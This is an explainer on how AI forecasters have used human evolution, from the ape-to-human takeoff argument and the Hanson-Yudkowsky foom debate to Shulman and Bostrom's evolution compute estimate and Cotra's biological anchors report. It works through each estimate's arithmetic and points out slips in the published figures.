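# Evolution as a compute estimate in AI forecasting: from the ape-to-human argument to the biological anchors report

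## Two arguments from human evolution to artificial intelligence

Natural selection is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason about almost any subject, so people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn two arguments from it. One, the ape-to-human argument, is that AI, too, could improve abruptly, because only a short time separates humans from their ape ancestors. The other, the feasibility argument, is that engineers can produce intelligence because an unguided process already has. Researchers later quantified the feasibility argument by adding up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", biological quantities used to estimate how much computation advanced AI would require, put the total at about 10^41 operations.

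### Basic terms

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Multiplying two grids of a thousand by a thousand numbers takes about two billion FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^41 is three orders of magnitude more than 10^38. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained AI model, not counting the FLOP used to run it afterwards. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s for a hundred days supply a little under 10^25 FLOP.

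Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that could take over most scientific research would probably qualify, while a program that beats everyone at chess falls far short. A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, such as "an even chance of transformative AI by 2045". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and its shape is how fast and smooth that transition is. People who agree on a timeline can still disagree about takeoff, for instance about whether it will last ten years or ten days.

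Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), proposed a test for slow takeoff that AI Impacts, a research group, later compared with the historical record. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report that instead measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. A discontinuity is a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend would predict, as when a test score that has risen by two points a year suddenly rises by forty. Takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity if capability rises smoothly but very steeply.

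### From apes to humans in a few million years

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks, in a long series of blog posts, about whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it would outpace the rest of the world. They called this rapid improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Yudkowsky discussed the same question in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and tried to answer the objections.

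Yudkowsky starts from the premise that the human and chimpanzee lines split recently, about five million years or a few hundred thousand generations ago. Since then the brain has grown, but only by a small factor. During the 2008 debate he called the human brain three times too large for a primate of human body size, while the 2013 report puts it at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The first figure is relative to a prediction from body size and the second to an actual ape, but the argument works with either, since both are far below a hundred. The layout of the brain also hardly changed. Humans have a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of small adjustments, on top of structures that chimpanzees also have. Yet the difference in power over the world is enormous: "we landed on the Moon and they didn't".

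Yudkowsky uses this to make a claim about returns, meaning how much extra ability each further stretch of selection produced. If every improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the intervals between improvements should have lengthened as hominid brains got better. On the dates he uses, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. A sceptic can answer that the interval between two named fossils doesn't measure how much cleverer the later one was. Yudkowsky accepts this and turns to tools, campfires, throat anatomy and a chart of brain size over time. He thinks they all show linear or slightly faster progress, though he describes this argument as hand-waving.

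His argument from energy is stronger. The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with fewer neurons. If the benefit of extra thinking no longer justified the energy it used, selection would favour a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew instead, so better neural algorithms must have increased the benefit of additional neurons relative to the energy they used.

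This supports the claim that natural selection met no sharp rise in difficulty on the way up to the human level, but it does not yet show that AI will improve abruptly. For that, Yudkowsky needs a premise about feedback, which he illustrated in the 2008 debate with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year has total receipts that grow linearly, y = m·t. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has holdings that grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = m·y, and therefore exponentially, y = e^(m·t). Natural selection worked on hominid brains from outside, and no hominid could rewrite its own neurons. An AI that improves its own algorithms would be like the second investor, and Yudkowsky expected its progress either to stall or to accelerate uncontrollably, with very little room in between.

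He added that he did not think such equations could really describe a self-improving AI. The feedback premise also does not rest on fossil evidence, so one can accept everything he wrote about hominids and still expect an AI's self-improvement to stall. EURISKO, an early program that modified some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stopped improving.

### Culture as the explanation

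Yudkowsky had written an imaginary dialogue, set before civilisation, in which a sceptic insists that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Hanson replied in a comment that useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so a valuable change in protohuman brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through culture, by imitation and communication, and this leakage reduces the advantage of whoever had them first. He had already observed that farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers than some earlier innovations in the history of life, and attributed this mainly to leakier information. Anyone who expects one AI to pull away from the rest, as humans pulled away from chimpanzees, therefore has to explain what would stop the others from copying it.

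Culture also affects how much of humans' gain over chimpanzees can be credited to the brain, and Yudkowsky's report carefully states this objection to his own view. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and they communicate far better. The more that population size and writing explain humans' ability to build nuclear weapons, the less is left for larger brains and better neural algorithms to explain. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses once, then most of the human gain came from a one-time change, and a somewhat better brain would not produce another gain like it.

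His answers are uneven. He argues that chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. This seems right, and it means that culture requires a certain level of individual ability. He also suggests that humans may be only just over the threshold for accumulating knowledge. AIs that could copy themselves and hand over complete skills would accumulate it far more efficiently than people, who have to talk to one another. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot, and he concludes that such thresholds are hard to confirm or refute from growth records. Still, the Moon landing is poor evidence about individual brains, because it was the work of a civilisation.

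### What selection favoured in chimpanzees

Christiano objected to the inference on different grounds in a 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes him as taking over the gradualist side of the dispute from Hanson with this post. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes the post's passage on chimpanzees at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

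A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection did little to improve these abilities. There may well be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at them but that selection never favoured. Once hominids lived in ways that rewarded such abilities, the abilities could improve rapidly without any abrupt change in fitness, which is what selection acts on. Christiano adds that human intelligence greatly increases the fitness of groups, but selection acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, "will be optimizing for usefulness" the whole time, so he expects usefulness to climb fairly steadily.

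In a comment under Ngo's post, Rohin Shah drew a comparison with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and may learn it unusually fast. Anyone who tracks only the physicist's algebra will see a sharp jump that doesn't appear in their physics.

Ngo points out that the strength of the reply depends on two separate claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if selection had favoured cultural ability all along. The second is that developers will continually optimise for whatever makes their AIs more capable. He gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. He warned that he found them very difficult to pin down, so this figure is not very reliable.

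He answers the first claim by noting that ordinary gains in memory or social skill could suddenly make culture valuable, whatever selection had favoured before. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average about 1/(1 − p) steps, so raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from ten steps to twenty. In answer to the second claim, he expects researchers to spend long periods pursuing the wrong approaches while computing power grows, until somebody has the missing idea.

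Yudkowsky had considered a point close to Christiano's five years earlier. He accepted that selection on hominid brains had almost certainly intensified, perhaps by a great deal, because competition between humans depends on brains far more than competition between scorpions does. The gap between chimpanzees and humans might then have come from a lot of selection at ordinary rates of return. This preserves his claim that returns did not fall off, but it gives up much of the idea that a little more selection produced a great deal more ability. That idea makes the human case look like a precedent for an abrupt takeoff.

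### The feasibility argument

The feasibility argument is older and depends less on the fossil record. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a version of it in 1976, using an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and animals show the same about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument compactly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, that if evolution could do that, then humans can produce AI of that level before long, and that such AI will therefore exist before long unless something intervenes. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which Chalmers defends by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, while engineers have both.

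Yudkowsky uses two standard results from population genetics to quantify how inefficient natural selection is. A new mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N individuals the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage in a population of half a million, a mutation has a 6% chance of spreading, which would take 875 generations. Selection also cannot work towards a distant goal through useless intermediate stages. For example, the freely rotating wheel is easy for engineers but has evolved only a handful of times.

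These facts make it plausible that an engineer gets more out of each attempt than natural selection does. They don't show that engineers can do better overall, because natural selection had vast numbers of organisms and hundreds of millions of years to make up for its inefficiency. There is also a selection effect, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved, and even a wildly improbable success would look unremarkable to them. Finally, Chalmers's "before long" has no date, so his premises could be true even if the necessary computation is a century away.

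Moravec is better known for a different calculation. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of a human brain and used the growth of computer hardware to project when machines would match it. During the 2008 debate Yudkowsky judged the hardware forecast more or less right but suspected that the figure for the brain was too high, though he offered only "a very rough eyeball estimate" of his own. Moravec's calculation covers the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but not the computation needed to find its design, which could be far larger.

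### Slope and total cost

The ape-to-human argument concerns the ratio between the compute needed for ape-level and human-level AI, which determines how quickly AI progresses near the human level and so matters to takeoff, while the feasibility argument, once someone attaches a number to it, concerns the total compute needed for human-level AI and matters to timelines. Suppose that ape-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP of training compute and human-level AI takes 10^31, and that the largest training runs grow tenfold every year. AI then goes from ape level to human level in one year. If the figures are 10^40 and 10^41, the transition still takes one year but happens ten years later. If they are 10^35 and 10^41, human-level AI arrives on that same later date, but the transition takes six years.

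The two arguments need different evidence. Estimating the slope requires knowing what changed between apes and humans, how strongly selection favoured the change, and how much of the resulting power comes from culture. Estimating the total requires the number of worms in the Cambrian seas, which is irrelevant to the slope, as well as how many operations each worm's neurons performed and how long such animals lived.

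Luck also affects the two quantities differently. Yudkowsky argues that the interval between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans is too short to have plausibly included a hugely improbable step, so the slope is probably about what it appears to be. Such a step could have happened much earlier, in which case the computation that happened on Earth would understate what evolution usually needs.

Writers used both arguments in the same years, sometimes in the same text. Chalmers's paper came out between the 2008 debate and the 2013 report. In that report, Yudkowsky inferred the slope from hominid history and also held that intelligence should be no harder for engineers to produce than it was for natural selection. But he refused to derive a date from either argument by counting operations. He considered attempts to predict AI from the growth of computing power "entirely pointless", because better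 algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already published an estimate of how much computation a rerun of evolution would take.

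## The first estimates of evolution's computing cost

Before anyone estimated how many operations evolution had performed, Moravec compared the pace of natural selection with that of engineering. Moravec wrote that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while machines were growing more complex ten million times as fast, or doubling every year and a half. The comparison leaves out how much work natural selection did in total, so nobody could use it to estimate how much computation repeating evolution would take.

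Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to replicate the evolution of intelligence. The calculation takes up only a few pages of the paper, which is mostly about selection effects. They first distinguish two versions of the feasibility argument, one that leaves open which method engineers will use and one in which engineers run genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each with a "fitness function", and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best scorers.

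The version with genetic algorithms needs the extra premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, all the relevant selection in humanity's past. One can check this premise with arithmetic.

### Which animals to count

Most of what natural selection did on Earth is irrelevant to evolving a mind in software. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to re-evolve the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, which may have taken a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider starting the count at the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, citing the AI researcher Shane Legg. They also mention Eric Baum's opposing argument that some earlier developments matter too, because the way genomes are organised is useful to an evolutionary search.

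The number of organisms depends heavily on which kinds are counted. About 4–6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus) are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans.

But organisms are the wrong unit anyway. In a genetic algorithm the expensive part is usually scoring the candidates, and to score a candidate mind one plausibly has to let its brain develop, learn and think. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Erring on the high side, they give every insect a fruit fly's brain:

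10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons.

They multiply the insect count by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and everything else, which brings the total to 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 humans, with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans contributed less than a ten-millionth of the total.

### What a neuron costs

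Shulman and Bostrom take their estimates of the computing power needed to simulate one neuron from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report on copying a human brain into software. An extremely simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents across a neuron's membrane, needs 1,200,000. A multicompartmental model, which divides each neuron into many segments and computes them separately, needs three or four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as a single unit could need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model.

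They then suppose that a computer gets through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than nature did. The required speed is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron),

and the published answer is a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

The top of that range follows from the inputs, but the bottom doesn't. The least demanding model Shulman and Bostrom describe needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only about one operation every seventeen minutes. Assuming that most insects have a few thousand neurons would explain only part of the difference, and they describe no other step that would explain the rest, so the printed figure is probably a slip. The table shows the results of multiplying out their inputs, rounded to the nearest power of ten before the conversion to a total.

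| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

All ten orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest entries come from the choice of neuron model. The other inputs are also uncertain, but they matter much less. Assuming smaller insect brains would lower the estimates by one or two orders of magnitude. The assumed billion years is too long by less than a factor of two, since the common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and already had a primitive nervous system.

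The choice of model depends on what a simulation has to preserve, and in 2012 there was little agreement about that. A later report from Open Philanthropy estimated the compute needed to match the human brain's performance. Its author thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Spread over about 10^11 neurons, those figures come to 10^4 and 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. If he is right, the detailed models probably use far more compute than necessary when the goal is to reproduce a brain's abilities and not its membrane currents. Insect neurons may need even less compute, because human neurons have unusually many synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another.

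### Speed and total

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is a speed, so converting it to training compute, which is a total, requires multiplying by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10^7. The printed range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s becomes roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, or 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 with the low end recalculated. The total doesn't depend on the one-year deadline, since a machine that took ten years would need a tenth of the speed to perform the same number of operations. The recalculated low end happens to be close to the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's 2020 report.

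The computer's speed and the total number of operations are easy to confuse, and Bostrom seems to have confused them in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he repeated the calculation. An explainer on PsyPost, a psychology news site, uses the book's inputs of 10^25 neurons, a billion years and a one-year run. Assuming that each neuron needs up to a million calculations per second, it arrives at a computer speed of about 10^39 calculations per second (10^40 without intermediate rounding). But in another passage of the book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom gives 10^31 to 10^44 as the number of operations needed to simulate everything that neurons have ever done. He presents the same figures there as a total, which makes the total thirty million times smaller than the 2012 calculation implies.

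The discrepancy does not matter where it occurs, because Bostrom is comparing the range with a computing capacity of 10^85 operations, but it would seriously distort a comparison with Cotra's figure.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) summarised this part of the book for an online discussion. Christiano used the unit "FLOPSyears" in a comment there on whether a cheap rerun of evolution could be disruptive. One FLOPSyear is the work a machine does in a year at 1 FLOP/s, so the duration is part of the unit and can't be left out.

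### A century of Moore's law

In 2012 the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s. Computing power has long grown exponentially, a trend loosely called Moore's law, and Shulman and Bostrom put the recent pace at a factor of ten every 6.7 years. They concluded that even another century of this growth would not close the gap, and that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add only a few orders of magnitude.

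The claim that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough is barely true at the published low end. At 6.7 years per factor of ten, a hundred years brings just under fifteen factors of ten, which takes the K computer's 10^16 almost exactly to 10^31. The conclusion is safer with the recalculated low end of 10^34, which would take about 120 years to reach. The estimate with extremely simple neurons would take about 140 years, and the top of the range nearly 190.

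All of these dates depend on the growth rate, and the available measurements disagreed. According to a summary by AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report estimated that FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. In the same report, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years over the whole record and every 3.5 years in the most recent stretch. A century of growth at the 7.7-year rate yields thirteen orders of magnitude. At the 3.5-year rate it yields more than twenty-eight, enough for even the most detailed neuron models in the table. The fastest growth on record shouldn't be expected to last a century, but the conclusion that a century isn't enough depended as much on the assumed growth rate as on the estimate for evolution.

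### What a cleverer search might save

Shulman and Bostrom didn't expect anyone to repeat evolution neuron by neuron. Natural selection was not aiming at intelligence, and they list a good many ways in which it wasted effort from the point of view of someone who is:

- Bigger or better brains use energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them even where cleverness pays.
- In very deadly surroundings an animal may not live long enough to profit from what it learns.
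- Much selection goes into contests that have nothing to do with thinking, such as the one between immune systems and parasites.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and nothing in the process takes advantage of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, where a human would notice the problem and change the test.

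An engineer could avoid most of this fairly easily, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that they have no basis for estimating how much that would save. The savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", they write. The run with extremely simple neurons, for example, needs 10^37 FLOP/s. If a better search saves five orders of magnitude, the run still needs 10^16 K computers. With a saving of 25 orders of magnitude, it needs only a ten-thousandth of one K computer and was already affordable in 2012.

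The calculation also omits the computation needed to simulate animals' bodies and surroundings, which natural selection did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and that a good test of a creature could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Requiring realistic physics would make the estimate much larger, and requiring accuracy down to the microscopic level would make the simulation impossible. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live and reproduce at the speed of real bodies, so the important stages might take millions of years.

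A commenter in Grace's reading group, leplen, thought these estimates concerned the easy part. Somebody would still have to devise a series of problems on which general intelligence beats specialised tricks, and in leplen's view nobody knows how to do that. This seems a fair complaint about the whole approach, because an evolutionary search with enough compute but a bad test will produce creatures that are very good at that test, whether or not they are generally intelligent.

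Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward simulation is "severely out of reach", and that the argument from genetic algorithms depends on savings of perhaps thirty orders of magnitude, which they didn't try to estimate. They fell back on the other version of the feasibility argument, which needs no computing budget. They treated the number as an obstacle to one route to AI and did not claim that AI by any route would need at most this much computation. They also allowed that the figure might be too low, both because of the environment and because evolution might need many planets to succeed once. Their generous neuron count and list of avoidable waste could have formed part of an argument for an upper bound, but they didn't make that argument.

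### Winfield's estimate in energy

Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, also wanted to show that evolving a human-level AI would take too many resources, which he measured in joules. He was disputing the assumption, made by Chalmers among others, that artificial evolution would play a large part in producing superhuman AI. He seems to have started independently of Shulman and Bostrom, since in his blog post *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (Winfield, 2014) he thanked a commenter for a reference and said that he was now reading Bostrom's paper.

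Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the conference paper behind the post, first sets an upper bound on the energy used by natural evolution by adding up all the energy that living things have captured from sunlight. He assumes 3,000 exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules) a year for the 390 million years since plants spread over the land, and 1,500 EJ a year for the roughly three billion years before that, when only the sea was productive. The total is about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, compared with the 539 EJ that humanity used in 2010.

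For a lower bound, Winfield follows only the direct ancestors of humans, in seven stages from single-celled organisms to hominids. At each stage he multiplies the energy that one individual uses before it reproduces by the population size and the number of generations. For example, the hominid stage has 1,000 individuals at a time, each using 8,500 kilojoules a day for 15 years, over 400,000 generations. He admits that the population sizes are little more than guesses. The seven stages add up to about 8,000 EJ, of which the mammals account for more than two thirds. This calculation also contains an arithmetical error. The stated result for every stage is ten times the product of its inputs, so the lower bound should be about 800 EJ. The error hardly matters, because the bounds are now almost ten orders of magnitude apart.

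Winfield then gives the energy needed for evolution in a computer as E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p the population size and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. Evolving a controller of perhaps 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot might take 1,000 generations of 100 robots. An ordinary workstation could do this in ten hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per robot. More complex creatures soon require much more computing. He cites a study that used 100 CPU-years to evolve virtual animals only to move efficiently over ridged ice.

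A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. From the number of synapses, Winfield infers that e would be 10^10 to 10^12 times greater for a human-level creature than for the robot, and probably more, since cleverer creatures take longer to test. The blog post and his later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, both put e at 0.1 EJ. He multiplies this by a million to cover populations, generations, co-evolving species and failed attempts, and gets 100,000 EJ, close to 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

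Neither factor is well supported. The 0.1 EJ is 10^15 times the robot's 90 joules, a thousand times beyond the top of Winfield's own scale. Longer tests might explain the difference, but he doesn't show how. Multiplying the 9,000 kilojoules of the entire robot experiment by 10^10 also gives 0.1 EJ, but that would count the population and the generations twice. The factor of a million, by contrast, is too low. The robot experiment already involved 100,000 individuals, so Winfield is assuming that human-level intelligence takes only ten times as many trials to evolve as a 100-neuron controller. He himself calls the factor very optimistic.

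An estimate in energy is also less useful for forecasting decades ahead, because the joules needed for a given computation fall as hardware improves. The figure of 200 years of energy assumes 2014 efficiency, whereas a total in FLOP is the same on any hardware.

Winfield considers how much of life on Earth had to exist for humans to evolve, a question that Shulman and Bostrom pass over quickly. His lower bound leaves out insects after their lineage split from ours, although he points out that humans and many of their ancestors depended on insects for food, as flowering plants do for pollination. He doubts that anyone can separate the species that mattered from those that didn't, and he expects that people who want to evolve complex AI will have to evolve whole ecosystems along with it. The neuron count also depends heavily on which species are included. With Winfield's 1,000 hominids and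 10^11 neurons each, the human line had about 10^14 neurons alive at a time, eleven orders of magnitude fewer than the 10^25 that Shulman and Bostrom get by including every insect.

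## How the 2020 biological anchors report reached 10^41 operations

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range for evolution's compute that was at least ten orders of magnitude wide, and they did not turn it into a date. Eight years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, chose a central value and made it one input to a forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tries to estimate the year in which somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI (TAI).

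### From training compute to a probability for each year

Cotra starts by estimating the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this number, so she spreads her probability over values from about 10^23 FLOP to beyond 10^41. She then forecasts how much companies will spend on their largest training runs, how many FLOP a dollar will buy, and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the FLOP needed. The probability that a transformative model could be trained by a given year is the share of the distribution that the largest project could afford by then.

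Suppose the requirement has a 20% chance of being 10^31 FLOP, a 50% chance of being 10^35 and a 30% chance of being 10^40. In some later year, the largest project can spend $100 billion and a dollar buys 10^21 FLOP, so the project can use 10^32 FLOP. If algorithms have become a thousand times more efficient since 2020, this is equivalent to 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is enough if the requirement is 10^31 or 10^35, so the forecast for that year is 70%.

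Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarized Cotra's assumptions in 2022. She assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of about a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The assumed pace of algorithmic progress depends on the anchor. These assumptions gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

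The method treats compute as the main obstacle. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, wrote a plain-language account of the report in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He points out that a project also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. If providing those attempts proves very hard, transformative AI could arrive well after the compute for it becomes affordable.

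### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

To estimate the requirement, Cotra takes the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Five of her six anchors use Open Philanthropy's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020) produced that estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods.

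Carlsmith's mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10^13 and about 10^17 FLOP/s. He argues that the brain's other signalling processes would add little to this total. In his other methods, he scales up from parts of the brain that engineers can already imitate, derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and reasons from how much information its parts exchange.

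His figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is the midpoint of the mechanistic range, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra multiplies this by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains, so her transformative model runs at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads a thousand times as fast therefore uses as many FLOP per subjective second as a brain.

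### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. This is only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra raises the estimate to a median of 10^27 FLOP, mainly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to acquire some other way.

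She then lowers the probability of small values in all her distributions, reasoning that companies would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. She gives no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This eliminates about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median to 10^28, but barely affects the anchors with high compute estimates.

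For the three neural-network anchors she multiplies several quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra assumes P is about 3 × 10^14, because existing networks perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

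Cotra applies the formula to a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. People need hours to learn a game, so she sets the horizon at one hour. The model is somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 samples, each an hour long:

3,600 × 10^11 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

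Her printed formula uses 10^11 for the parameter count, but her answer requires 3 × 10^9. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the training run would cost about $200 million. She thinks this cost explains why nobody had demonstrated such a model.

The three neural-network anchors differ only in the horizon. The short range is from 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium range from 1,000 to 10^6 seconds (about 12 days), and the long range from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds. (Cotra gives the long range a lower end of 8.8 hours, but that doesn't fit her median of one year.) A model that answers customer service calls probably has a short horizon, since it is usually obvious within a sentence or two whether a reply makes sense. A model that has to learn unfamiliar skills as well as humans do might have a very long one. Natural selection took many generations to produce that ability, and the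 benefits of learning slightly faster may have taken months or years to appear. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor uses the same formula but relies more on evolution. P is now the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. The reasoning is that natural selection searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and engineers might manage something similar. Cotra also bases the horizon on evolution, setting it between one year and 32 years, comparable to a generation. The amount of training data, however, comes from machine learning rather than from the number of animals that lived.

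Cotra doubts that researchers could design anything so compact soon. She also points out that mice have genomes about as large as ours. If the genome sets the amount of data needed, training a mouse-like model to pick up new video games should cost two or three million dollars rather than $200 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that by 2020, but they had no such model.

The table lists Cotra's medians and weights, along with her assumptions about algorithmic progress. "Room" is the largest total reduction, in orders of magnitude, that she assumes better algorithms could achieve this century.

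| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 4 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 |
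| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors all draw on evolutionary history, and together they have 35% of the weight. Only the evolution anchor, which has 10%, depends on the count of animals.

### Where the weights come from

Cotra got the evolution anchor's 10% by subtraction. She first judged that there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or something requiring less compute would be enough. She then gave the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute an 80% chance, and assigned the difference to evolution. Within that 80%, she gave the three anchors requiring the least compute 35% combined and the medium horizon 30%, which left 15% for the long horizon.

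These judgements are uncertain, and Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third. If they kept her 90%, they would have to give the evolution anchor about 57%, which would make it dominate the forecast.

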